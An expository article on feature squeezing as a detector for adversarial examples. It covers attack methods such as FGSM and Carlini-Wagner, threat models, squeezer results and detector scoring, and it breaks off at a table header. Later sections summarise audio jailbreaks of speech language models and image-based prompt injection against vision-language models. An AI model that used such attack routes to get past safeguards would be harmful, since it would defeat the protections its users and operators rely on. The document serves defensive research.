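# Feature squeezing: a defence against adversarial examples that removes exact feature values

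## Adversarial examples and what an attacker needs to know

Feature squeezing is a way of detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies them. Xu, Evans and Qi proposed it for image classifiers in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), which they presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2018. The detector makes a coarser copy of each image, for instance by rounding every pixel to one of a few brightness levels, and runs the model on both versions. If the two predictions differ sharply, it flags the image as an attack.

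Xu and colleagues argued that rounding merges many distinct inputs into one and so leaves an attacker a smaller space to search. Their argument does not depend on keeping anything secret, although people sometimes describe the method as hiding exact feature values from attackers.

### Classifiers and the inputs that fool them

A classifier is a function that takes a list of measured values, called features, and returns a probability for each class. In a greyscale photograph, each feature is the brightness of one pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Features can also be yes-or-no properties. In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) studied Drebin, a malware detector that represents an Android app as a list of ones and zeros. One entry is 1 if the app asks for permission to send text messages and 0 if it does not, and thousands of others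 work the same way.

A model takes features $x$ and outputs $g(x)$, a probability for each class. With three classes, $g(x)$ might be (0.90, 0.07, 0.03). The model's answer is the class with the largest probability. Researchers often write $g(x)$ for this answer too, as in the conditions that follow.

An attacker starts from an input $x$ that the model classifies correctly and looks for a changed input $x'$ such that

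$$g(x') \neq g(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta(x, x') \leq \epsilon .$$

Here $\Delta$ measures distance and $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. This is the untargeted version, where any wrong answer will do. A targeted attacker wants a particular wrong class $t$, so the condition on the left becomes $g(x') = t$. The difference between $x'$ and $x$ is the perturbation. Without a budget the attack would be trivial, since an attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The budget is a substitute for human judgement, because nobody has a formula for when a person would notice a change.

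Three distances are in common use. If a four-pixel image goes from (0.20, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90) to (0.25, 0.50, 0.60, 0.90), its pixel values change by 0.05, 0, −0.10 and 0.

- The L∞ distance is the largest change to any one feature, ignoring its sign: 0.10.
- The L2 distance is the Euclidean length of the whole change: √(0.05² + 0.10²), or about 0.11.
- The L0 distance is the number of features that changed: 2.

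The choice of distance strongly affects how an attack changes an image. Xu and colleagues ran several attacks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One attack, which limits the L∞ distance, altered about 98% of the pixels, on average by no more than 0.004, or one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary digital image. Another, which minimises the L0 distance, altered 0.3% of the pixels and changed at least one of them by about 0.9, most of the way from black to white.

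None of these distances captures everything a real attacker might do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call budgets based on such distances a highly limited model of real threats. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters as long as the altered program still does its damage. Carlini and colleagues still defend the budgets as a minimum standard, because a model that fails against small, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

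### What the gradient is good for

Training a neural network means reducing a loss $J$, a number that is large when the prediction is far from the correct label $y$. The gradient of $J$ with respect to the input has one number per feature, which is the rate at which the loss rises as that feature increases. An attacker who can compute this gradient therefore knows, for every pixel at once, whether brightening or darkening it pushes the model towards a mistake.

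Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-line attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters and $\nabla_x J$ is the gradient. Taking the sign discards the steepness of each slope and keeps its direction, so every pixel with a nonzero slope moves up or down by exactly $\epsilon$. The L∞ distance between the result and the original image is therefore $\epsilon$.

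Goodfellow and colleagues explained how such tiny steps could be enough by starting with a simple model, a weighted sum of the features with weights $w$. Moving each feature by $\epsilon$, up or down to match the sign of its weight, changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of features and $m$ the average size of a weight. Suppose a colour image has 224 × 224 pixels with three values each, or 150,528 features, and the average size of a weight is 0.01. With $\epsilon$ at 0.004, one feature shifts the sum by only 0.00004, but all of them together shift it by about 6. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same effect to occur. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, an $\epsilon$ of 0.25 left the digits readable to people but made one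 network of that period misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

They also pointed out that an 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should give the same answer whenever every change falls below that precision. This now reads like a premise for feature squeezing, which makes the precision coarser still.

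Tests of the defence often use other attacks as well. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps and clips the result after each step to keep it within the budget. DeepFool treats the boundaries between classes as locally flat and looks for the shortest L2 step across one. The Jacobian saliency map approach (JSMA) ranks pixels by how much changing each would raise the probability of the target class, then changes a few of them heavily. The Carlini-Wagner attacks, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, use optimisation to balance causing a wrong answer against keeping the perturbation small, with a version for each of the three distances.

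Xu and colleagues timed all the attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using 100 images per attack. The figures for targeted attacks are for attempts to make the model choose the class numbered just after the correct one.

| Attack | Distance | Goal | Seconds per image | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | L∞ | untargeted | 0.02 | 85% |
| BIM | L∞ | untargeted | 0.2 | 92% |
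| DeepFool | L2 | untargeted | 0.4 | 98% |
| JSMA | L0 | targeted | 8.4 | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | targeted | 10.4 | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | L∞ | targeted | 225 | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner | L0 | targeted | 367 | 100% |

Needing a few minutes of computation on a desktop computer will not stop a motivated attacker. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) makes this a rule for evaluating defences, under which a defence that only slows attacks from one second to ten has not increased robustness.

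### What an attacker may know

All of these attacks need gradients, so the attacker needs the model or something close to it. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) split what an attacker may know into four parts: the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. For a defended system, the list should also include the defence itself, including any randomness in it, and the output that the system returns to its users, which may be a bare label, a full list of probabilities or nothing.

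Of the things an attacker might know, the feature set matters most for a defence reputed to hide feature values, and it is hard to keep secret. An attacker who supplies an image already knows its features, because they are the pixels. A malware detector's features are easier to hide, because an outsider may struggle to work out which properties of a program it measures. Biggio and Roli point out that the attacker still needs at least a rough idea of these features. For example, adding code that never runs has no effect on a detector that only monitors what a program does while running.

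NIST (2025), the US standards institute, groups attackers into three levels of knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system. A black-box attacker can send it queries and see the answers but knows little or nothing else. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, and might know a network's architecture but not its parameters. Usage varies. For example, *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* applies "black-box" to a 2018 threat model in which the attacker knows the feature set.

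The distinction between static and adaptive attackers causes more trouble in reading the results on feature squeezing. A static attacker attacks the model without taking the defence into account, while an adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the attack against it. NIST's definition of white-box includes knowledge of the defence, but many papers use the word for full access to the model alone. In the main experiments of Xu and colleagues, the attacker knows every parameter of the classifier but does not know that a squeezer is running beside it, and so is white-box with respect to the model but still static.

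An attacker without access to the model can train a substitute, or surrogate model, on similar data or on the target's outputs, and compute gradients on that. This works because adversarial examples often transfer: an input made to fool one model also fools another. Withholding a model's parameters therefore protects it less than one might expect. When Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits using one network and tested them on a second, differently trained network, the second misclassified 40.9% of them, compared with around 1% of ordinary digits.

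### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even when the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Researchers who evaluate defences against adversarial examples adopted this rule. Algorithms get leaked or published, and Carlini and colleagues hold that a defender cannot reasonably expect the defence algorithm to stay secret, even if the attacker has only black-box access to the model.

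The principle allows a secret if the defender can easily replace it when it gets out and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. Fresh random numbers drawn for each input are acceptable, provided that the attacker is allowed to know their distribution. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because an attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

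The rule also has a logical basis, because robustness means that no attack within the budget succeeds, and a failed attack is evidence of this only if the attacker was really trying. An off-the-shelf attack may fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. The standard example is gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. An attacker who knows about the masking can recover a usable direction from queries or by choosing a different loss. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and they regard resisting them as a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner tested such attackers in 2017, but only to show that some defences failed even against them. They later regretted not making that purpose explicit, and they discourage others from citing the paper to support the practice.

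Later results support the strict view. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten detection methods in early work, and that seven of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 relied on masked gradients. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then circumvented thirteen more defences. The designers of those thirteen had tried adaptive attacks themselves, but not thoroughly enough.

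### Defences in 2017 and since

Research on evading classifiers goes back at least to work on spam filters in 2004, but the discovery around 2013 that deep networks can also be evaded led to a rush of proposed defences. By 2017 the most successful was adversarial training, in which the defender generates adversarial examples, labels them correctly and adds them to the training data. Xu and colleagues objected that this at least doubles the computation needed for training and offers no assurance against attacks the defender did not anticipate. The strongest version, by Madry and colleagues, trained on BIM attacks from random starting points and did well on MNIST but much less well on CIFAR-10.

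Gradient masking was already losing favour as a defence. Its best-known example, defensive distillation, trained a second network on the softened outputs of a first, which left the second with gradients close to zero. Carlini and Wagner defeated it within a year (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*). Other groups left the classifier unchanged and trained a separate detector to recognise attacks. This required large numbers of adversarial examples, and the detector tended to overfit to the attacks in its training set.

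Feature squeezing requires no change to the model. It also needs no adversarial examples, because the defender sets the alarm threshold using only legitimate inputs. Its closest relative, MagNet, also compares predictions before and after filtering an image, but it filters with a trained neural network, whereas feature squeezing uses fixed operations such as rounding and blurring. Xu and colleagues conceded that robustness against adaptive attackers needed further study.

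No later method has solved the problem. NIST lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing (averaging a model's predictions over noisy copies of the input) and formal verification as the most promising directions, but notes that each reduces accuracy or requires a lot of computation. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that no current defence combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness against the attacks that deployed image-and-text systems face.

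## How squeezing removes exact values from an input

A squeezer maps many different inputs to a single coarser one. Xu and colleagues began by observing that image files record more detail than a classifier needs. An ordinary colour pixel can take about 16.7 million values, yet people easily recognise objects in black-and-white pictures. The unneeded detail gives an attacker more to adjust.

Of the three squeezers tested, bit-depth reduction rounds each pixel value on its own, while the median filter and non-local means compute each pixel's new value from other parts of the image.

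### Rounding to fewer levels

An ordinary digital image stores each value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels. Reducing it to $i$ bits leaves $2^i$ levels. For a value $x$ between 0 and 1, the squeezed value is

$$Q(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}\big(x\,(2^i - 1)\big)}{2^i - 1}.$$

Multiplying stretches the scale so that the permitted levels fall on whole numbers, and rounding moves each value to the nearest one. Dividing then returns the result to the scale the model uses.

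The original values that round to the same level form a cell. At 4 bits there are 16 levels, spaced 1/15 (about 0.067) apart, so each cell is 1/15 wide, except for the two at black and white, which are half as wide. In an 8-bit image a full cell holds 17 neighbouring brightness levels, and after rounding the model receives the same value for all of them.

Squeezing can remove or enlarge a small change, depending on the pixel's original value. Values between 0.367 and 0.433 round to 0.400, so if an attacker moves a pixel from 0.40 to 0.43, the change disappears. If the attacker moves a pixel from 0.42 to 0.45, the first value rounds to 0.400 and the second to 0.467, so the change grows from 0.03 to 0.067.

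Rounding to 1 bit can greatly enlarge small differences between pixels. Xu and colleagues describe an image whose pixels are all either 0.49 or 0.51. It looks uniformly grey, but rounding turns it into whatever black-and-white picture the attacker chose. They therefore do not propose a single squeezer as a complete defence, and their detector also uses the original image.

It is tempting to assume that the vanishing changes outnumber the growing ones. For evenly spread values they exactly balance. Xu and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it takes only a line of arithmetic. Suppose that pixel values are spread evenly across cells of width $w$, and that an attacker raises every value by $d$, which is smaller than $w$. A fraction $d/w$ of the pixels cross the edge of a cell and move by $w$, while the rest do not move at all. The average change after rounding is

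$$\frac{d}{w}\cdot w + \Big(1-\frac{d}{w}\Big)\cdot 0 = d .$$

With $d$ at 0.03 and 4-bit cells, 45% of the pixels move by 0.067 and the rest don't change, so the average change is still 0.03. The Euclidean length of the perturbation grows by a factor of $\sqrt{w/d}$, about 1.5, because squaring gives more weight to a few large changes than to many small ones.

The same holds for the weighted sum that Goodfellow and colleagues used to explain FGSM. In the earlier example, 150,528 features each moved by 0.004, shifting the sum by about 6. After rounding to 4 bits, only 6% of those features would change, but each would change by 0.067, so the expected shift would still be about 6. Rounding would therefore not reduce the average shift in a purely linear model with evenly spread inputs.

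### Why handwritten digits suit rounding better than photographs

Almost every pixel in an MNIST digit is close to black or white, so very few are near 0.5, the only cut-off in a 1-bit squeezer. Xu and colleagues point out that changing a pixel by 0.30 in either direction does not affect its rounded value if it started below 0.20 or above 0.80. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) notes that the limit on the size of the change is about 0.5 for a purely black-and-white image. Rounding therefore erases the perturbation on nearly every pixel.

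In colour photographs, the values between the extremes matter. *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* (2020) describes the pixel values of CIFAR-10 as normally distributed, which leaves no empty region for a cut-off. A classifier also needs more levels to recognise a squeezed photograph, which makes the cells narrower.

*Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes this as a conflict between accuracy and robustness. Wide cells with well-separated levels are hard for an attacker to cross, but they can merge values that the classifier needs to distinguish. The paper's simplest example is a one-pixel image whose value is near 0.6 for one class and near 1 for the other, so rounding to 0 or 1 turns both into 1. Rounding does help when the data form well-separated clusters.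 For an idealised model of such images, the paper proves that if a classifier withstands changes up to some small size, adding a suitable rounding step lets it withstand changes five times as large.

Measurements by Chen and colleagues, who attacked each classifier with full knowledge of the rounding, fit this account. On MNIST, where they allowed changes of up to 0.3, rounding to two levels raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 75.39%. On CIFAR-10, where they allowed changes of only 2/255 (about 0.008), rounding to 16 levels (4 bits) raised it from 4.20% to 6.72%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.01% to 92.71%. They then fitted the levels to the data by replacing each pixel with the nearest of 300 colours common in the training images. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was still only 7.60%, so the even spacing of the levels does not fully explain the poor result.

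Altering the images gives more direct evidence that the distribution of values matters. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) reports adversarial training on modified versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Blurring the MNIST digits, which creates more greys, made robustness much harder to achieve. With purely black-and-white digits, accuracy was almost the same with and without an attack. Pushing CIFAR-10 colours towards mid-grey lowered accuracy under attack to 33.0%.

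However, erasing large changes can cause errors, even on digits. A person may read two images as different digits although no pixel differs by more than about 0.5. A 1-bit squeezer can make those images identical. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* shows such pairs. After rounding, the classifier must give both images the same label, so at least one of them is misclassified.

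### Smoothing with the median filter

Rounding cannot undo an attack that changes a few pixels from black to white. Attackers who minimise the L0 distance make this kind of change. The result resembles salt-and-pepper noise, the scattered black and white dots that a faulty sensor produces. The median filter is a long-established way to remove such noise in image processing.

A median filter slides a small window across the image and replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window. If a 3×3 window contains 0.28, 0.29, 0.30, 0.30, 0.31, 0.31, 0.32, 0.33 and an altered pixel at 1.00, the median is the fifth value in order, 0.31. It would still be 0.31 if the altered pixel were 0.50. With the pixel at 1.00, the mean would be 0.38, so averaging would leave part of the attack in place and spread it to neighbouring pixels. A 3×3 median can filter out up to four extreme values out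 of nine.

Xu and colleagues often used a smaller 2×2 window, which covers the pixel and its neighbours above, to the left and diagonally above left. Four values have two in the middle, and they took the larger of these. One altered pixel cannot determine the result, but raising two pixels in the same window to white makes the result white. At the image's borders, where part of the window would be empty, they filled it with a mirror image of the nearby pixels.

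The median filter makes neighbouring pixels more alike without reducing the number of pixels or the number of levels each can take. Any detail narrower than the window may disappear, and a window as large as the image would turn almost everything into one colour. The choice of window size is therefore a compromise, much like the choice of bit depth.

### Smoothing with non-local means

Non-local means also averages pixels, but it chooses them by similarity rather than only by position. For each small patch of the image, it searches a larger area for patches that look alike and replaces the original with their weighted average:

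$$p' = \sum_i w(p, q_i)\, q_i .$$

Here $p$ is the original patch and the $q_i$ are the patches found in the search area. The weights $w$ sum to 1 and are larger for patches that look more like $p$. Xu and colleagues describe each setting with three numbers. For example, "11-3-4" means a search area of 11×11 pixels, patches of 3×3 pixels, and a filter strength of 4.

The method relies on noise that averages to zero. Parts of a clear sky share the same underlying colour but have different noise, so averaging them keeps the colour and cancels much of the noise. Averaging nine equally similar patches with independent noise would reduce the noise to a third of its original size. The method preserves edges better than ordinary blurring does, because it averages a patch containing an edge mostly with other patches that contain a similar one.

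This reasoning applies only loosely to adversarial perturbations, because they are not random. It still suggests that the filter should work better against many small changes than against a few large ones. A patch with one bright white pixel has few close matches to average with, so it may remain almost unchanged. Xu and colleagues left non-local means out of their MNIST tests because images of digits contain too few similar patches.

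### How many correct answers squeezing recovers

Xu and colleagues tested how far the squeezers undo an attack, using 100 correctly classified seed images from each of three datasets. The eleven attacks were FGSM, BIM and DeepFool, plus JSMA and the three Carlini-Wagner attacks with two targets each: the next class in the list and the class to which the model gave the lowest probability. They left out DeepFool on MNIST, where it made the digits unrecognisable, and JSMA on ImageNet, where it needed more memory than their computer had. All the attackers were static, and Xu and colleagues tuned the attacks to produce confident mistakes.

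The table gives the percentage of images the model classified correctly after squeezing. Accuracy on attacked images starts above zero because some attacks failed.

| Dataset | Squeezer | Attacked images | Legitimate images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 13.00% | 99.43% |
| MNIST | 1-bit | 62.70% | 99.33% |
| MNIST | median 2×2 | 48.10% | 99.28% |
| MNIST | median 3×3 | 55.30% | 98.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 2.27% | 94.84% |
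| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit | 20.55% | 94.55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4-bit | 44.82% | 93.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | median 2×2 | 77.27% | 89.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | non-local means 11-3-4 | 53.00% | 91.18% |
| ImageNet | none | 2.78% | 69.70% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit | 30.56% | 69.40% |
| ImageNet | 4-bit | 52.11% | 68.00% |
| ImageNet | median 2×2 | 68.11% | 65.40% |
| ImageNet | median 3×3 | 67.22% | 62.10% |
| ImageNet | non-local means 11-3-4 | 57.11% | 65.40% |

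The overall gain from rounding is about as large on ImageNet as on MNIST, but the attacks on MNIST were far larger, so this need not contradict the argument about digits. FGSM and BIM changed MNIST pixels by up to 0.30, compared with 0.016 or less on the colour images, and accuracy after 1-bit rounding was still 92% for FGSM and 87% for BIM. On ImageNet, accuracy on the same two attacks was 5% and 4% after 4-bit rounding.

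In the remaining MNIST results, rounding worked best when the attack did not push pixels across the 0.5 cut-off. For the L∞ version of the Carlini-Wagner attack, the largest change to any pixel averaged about 0.28, and rounding restored all of the images. The L2 version changed the most altered pixels by about 0.7, enough to cross the cut-off, and accuracy after rounding reached only 83% and 66% for the two targets. The L0 version turned pixels from black to white or white to black, and rounding restored none of the images.

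On CIFAR-10, the results by attack show how differently the squeezers behave. For targeted attacks, the table uses the next class as the target.

| Attack | Average largest change to a pixel value | No squeezer | 4-bit | Median 2×2 | Non-local means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (L∞) | 0.016 | 15% | 21% | 38% | 27% |
| BIM (L∞) | 0.008 | 8% | 29% | 56% | 46% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L∞) | 0.012 | 0% | 69% | 84% | 80% |
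| DeepFool (L2) | 0.028 | 2% | 72% | 83% | 76% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2) | 0.034 | 0% | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L0) | 0.650 | 0% | 7% | 88% | 11% |
| JSMA (L0) | 0.896 | 0% | 23% | 84% | 44% |

As expected, the median filter is the only one of the three that deals well with the L0 attacks. Surprisingly, it has the most trouble undoing FGSM and BIM, the two attacks in the list that need the least computation. Xu and colleagues suspected that this was because these attacks make larger perturbations than the more advanced ones. That explanation fits FGSM but not BIM, whose perturbations on CIFAR-10 were smaller than those of the L∞ Carlini-Wagner attack, both in the largest change and in Euclidean length. They left the question to future research.

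Size also does not explain a result on ImageNet. Rounding to 4 bits moves no value by more than 1/30, so it cannot restore a pixel that an attacker has changed by about 0.9. Yet it raised accuracy against the L0 Carlini-Wagner attack from 0% to 38% for one target and 67% for the other. The recovery must have come from the small rounding errors in the rest of the image. These attacks search for a perturbation that only just changes the prediction, so a slight disturbance may be enough to reverse that change. If so, rounding on photographs works at least partly by disrupting the perturbation rather than removing it, which would also fit the arithmetic for evenly spread values.

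A later test by Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found little benefit from combining 5-bit rounding with a 2×2 median filter on CIFAR-10. Under an FGSM attack with a budget of 8/255, accuracy was 35% with the squeezers and 39% without them. The attacker had white-box access and may have computed gradients with the squeezers in place. But when the researchers prepared the FGSM images on a separate network, accuracy was still no better with squeezing (62%) than without it (63%). In the original experiment, squeezing was least effective against FGSM.

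Squeezing can also reduce accuracy on legitimate images. On CIFAR-10, the 2×2 median filter raised accuracy by 75 percentage points on attacked images and lowered it by 5.55 on legitimate ones. If all mistakes count equally, squeezing every input is worthwhile only when more than about 7% of inputs are attacks. For 1-bit rounding on MNIST, the threshold is 0.2%. Xu and colleagues did not consider rounding good enough on its own for the colour datasets. Their detector uses the squeezed image for comparison, so it can keep the model's original answer for inputs that pass. It can also combine several squeezers.

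Simple squeezers did well in an open defence competition at the NIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. According to conference slides by Xu and colleagues, an entry based on JPEG compression came third with a score of 91.48, and a 2×2 median filter combined with several models came fourth with 91.20. The winner, a trained denoising network, scored 95.32. The attackers knew neither the target model nor the defence, and Xu and colleagues add that none of the top four entries withstands an adaptive attacker.

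### Combining squeezing with adversarial training

A defender can combine a squeezer with adversarial training, because the squeezer changes the input and adversarial training changes the model. Xu and colleagues tested this on all 10,000 MNIST test images, using 1-bit rounding and models trained on attacks limited to an L∞ perturbation of 0.3.

Against FGSM, rounding alone gave higher accuracy than adversarial training on FGSM examples at every budget from 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.3, the budget used in training, accuracy was 93.03% with rounding and 92.38% with adversarial training. Rounding also takes far less computation.

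The version of adversarial training by Madry and colleagues was stronger. It trains on BIM with random starts, also called projected gradient descent (PGD), and against that attack it outperformed rounding at budgets of 0.2 and 0.3, with a slight loss of accuracy on legitimate digits. At 0.4, a larger budget than any used in its training, its accuracy fell to 14.84%, while rounding alone reached 87.60% and the two together reached 94.21%. The 1-bit cut-off accounts for much of the difference, because a black pixel raised to 0.4 still rounds to black however the model was trained.

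These attackers did not know about the rounding. Chen and colleagues tested the same combination on more datasets, against attackers who did. On MNIST, rounding to two levels raised the accuracy of an adversarially trained model under attack from 92.72% to 97.32%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images with the same format and number of classes as MNIST, it lowered accuracy from 71.53% to 66.52%. On CIFAR-10, the best of four settings gave 47.20%, compared with 45.50% without rounding, and on German traffic signs the best gave 75.66%, compared with 74.34%. The large benefit is therefore mostly specific to MNIST.

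### Rounding inside a network

Engineers also round numbers inside neural networks to save memory and computation. Lin and colleagues found that rounding the intermediate values, or activations, usually makes a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples, even though rounding an input can remove perturbations.

Under an FGSM attack with a budget of 8/255, a CIFAR-10 network classified 39.3% of the attacked images correctly at full precision, 30.2% with activations rounded to 5 bits, and 19.0% with activations rounded to 4 bits. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed (94.8%, 94.7% and 93.9%), so testing the rounded network only on ordinary images would not have revealed the problem.

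To find the cause, they ran 128 images and their adversarial versions through the first layer of a network and measured how far apart the activations were, relative to their size. They then rounded both sets to 3 bits and measured again. Rounding reduced the distance for attacks with a budget of up to about 3/255 and increased it for larger budgets. The activations are probably clustered, because rounding evenly spread values would not reduce the distance at small budgets. Many activations in networks of this kind are zero, and a small change to a zero rounds away just as it does on a black MNIST pixel.

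Small perturbations usually grow as they pass through a network. Each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs by up to a factor called its Lipschitz constant, and the whole network can stretch it by at most the product of these constants. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 could together enlarge a difference by a factor of up to about 58. Rounding may therefore remove a perturbation at the input but magnify it a few layers later, once it has grown.

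Lin and colleagues addressed this with a training penalty that keeps each layer's factor close to 1 or below. With their strongest penalty in this comparison, a full-precision network reached 49.1% under the same attack and a 5-bit version reached 51.8%. Most of the improvement came from the penalty, but rounding now helped a little instead of hurting. *Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) found a related problem with rounding a network's weights. Adversarially trained networks were especially vulnerable to the rounding errors, so a defender cannot simply train a robust network and then compress it.

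### Squeezers for sound

A digital recording is a list of amplitudes, so the same operations can be applied to it. *A Study of the Removability of Speaker-Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) lists the common ones: rounding each amplitude to the nearest multiple of a fixed step, taking the median or mean over a sliding window, and compressing the sound with a format such as MP3. Xu and colleagues also mention lowering the sampling rate, because it had helped against hidden voice commands.

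In *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, Zhang, Mi and colleagues (2026) tested several of these on current speech recognisers. Their attack, T-SemAttack, aims to change how a recogniser represents the meaning of speech without making the recording unpleasant to hear. They prepared it on other speech models, without access to the tested recognisers, and did not optimise it against the squeezers. The table shows the word error rate of one recogniser, VibeVoice-ASR, on English speech. The rate can exceed 100% when the recogniser adds words that nobody said.

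| Added to the speech | No squeezer | Amplitude rounding | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 3.9% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| E2E-VGuard attack | 26.6% | 9.4% | 13.8% |
| AudioShield attack | 51.3% | 14.7% | 16.0% |
| T-SemAttack | 103.9% | 73.4% | 55.8% |

Both squeezers remove much of the effect of the two older attacks, but T-SemAttack still leaves the transcript useless. The difference is not due to loudness, because T-SemAttack is far quieter than AudioShield, which adds more energy than the speech itself contains. AudioPure, which uses a generative model to clean the recording, was the best defence in the test but still left an error rate of 21.6%.

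Many recent speech systems include a rounding step, because they convert sound into discrete tokens before a language model processes it. This step did not protect them from T-SemAttack, which Zhang and colleagues found changed 99.88% of the tokens from one such converter, compared with 56.12% for random noise of the same energy. As in the image networks of Lin and colleagues, the attack had moved the internal values across cell boundaries before they were rounded.

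Audio compression gives similarly partial protection to language models that accept speech. *AudioJailbreak* (2025) describes attacks that use sound to make such models give answers they are trained to refuse. AAC and MP3 compression lowered the attacks' success rate, but it stayed above 20%. One suggested reason is that a model that generates free text has a huge range of possible outputs, so a weakened perturbation can still change the response.

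An audio attack is easier to remove after it has been played through the air. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), the attack's success rate after noise reduction was 70% when the attacker supplied the original audio file, but 0% when a phone had recorded the same sound from a loudspeaker. Tests that feed files directly into a model may therefore underestimate how well a squeezer would protect a device that receives sound through a microphone.

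A newer option is a neural codec, a network trained to compress sound into a short series of codes and rebuild it. *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR* (2026) varies the number of rounding stages in the codec, much as Xu and colleagues varied the bit depth, and examines how the protection depends on the type of attack. It also warns that preprocessing defences can fail when attackers account for them.

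### Squeezers for text and for vision-language models

A spelling corrector can do for text what rounding does for brightness or amplitude. It maps a cell of many misspellings to one word. Xu and colleagues cite a proposal by Hosseini and others to correct spelling before text reaches a filter for abusive comments, so that the filter receives deliberately misspelled insults in their ordinary spelling. The limits resemble those of rounding. The corrector may change a misspelled insult to some other word if the misspelling is closer to that word, and it leaves correctly spelled synonyms for insults unchanged.

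For models that take both images and text, the usual squeezer is JPEG compression, which rounds the strengths of the light-and-dark patterns in each small block of an image rather than the pixel values. Xu and colleagues cite an early experiment on ordinary classifiers by Kurakin and others, in which even a very low JPEG quality of 10 out of 100 undid at most 30% of successful FGSM attacks with a budget of 16/255.

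*A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) tested JPEG compression against altered images that make a model follow an attacker's instructions. Across five open models, 3.92% to 7.84% of attacks using images from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes, still succeeded after compression. For ImageNet photographs, the range was 9.71% to 22.33%, and the rate was highest on the model for which the attacker had optimised the images.

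## How the detector compares predictions

Squeezing often restores the correct label on an attacked image, but it also makes the model misclassify some legitimate ones. Xu and colleagues' detector therefore uses squeezed copies only to check the model's prediction.

### The detection score

For each input, the detector works as follows:

1. Run the model on the original input $x$ to get a list of class probabilities, $g(x)$.
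2. Make one squeezed copy of the input for each squeezer and run the model on every copy.
3. Measure the distance between the original prediction and each of the others.
4. Keep the largest distance. If it exceeds a fixed threshold, reject the input as an attack. Otherwise, return the model's original answer.

The distance is the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of probabilities:

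$$\mathrm{score}(x, x_{sq}) = \lVert g(x) - g(x_{sq}) \rVert_1 .$$

Suppose a model with three classes returns (0.05, 0.92, 0.03) for an image and (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) for its squeezed copy. The differences are 0.75, 0.77 and 0.02, which add up to a score of 1.54. With the CIFAR-10 threshold of 1.1402, the detector would reject this image.

The score is twice the amount of probability that moves from some classes to others. In the example, the second class loses 0.77, and the other two gain a total of 0.77. The score ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the model assigns all the probability to one class before squeezing and to a different class after. The detector flags a CIFAR-10 image only if squeezing moves more than 57% of the probability. If the prediction goes from (0.60, 0.35, 0.05) to (0.30, 0.65, 0.05), the most likely class changes, but the score is only 0.60,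 so the detector doesn't flag the image. On MNIST the threshold was 0.0029, so moving 0.15% of the probability is enough to flag an image, even if the most likely class stays the same.

### Setting the threshold

To set the threshold, Xu and colleagues computed the score for each image in a sample of legitimate images and chose a value that no more than 5% of the scores exceeded. The detector needs no other training. In use, a detector with three squeezers runs the model four times on every input instead of once.

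The threshold also indicates how much a squeezer disturbs legitimate images. These are some of the single squeezers tested on CIFAR-10, each with its own threshold, and the three-squeezer combination that did best:

| Squeezer | Threshold | Successful attacks detected |
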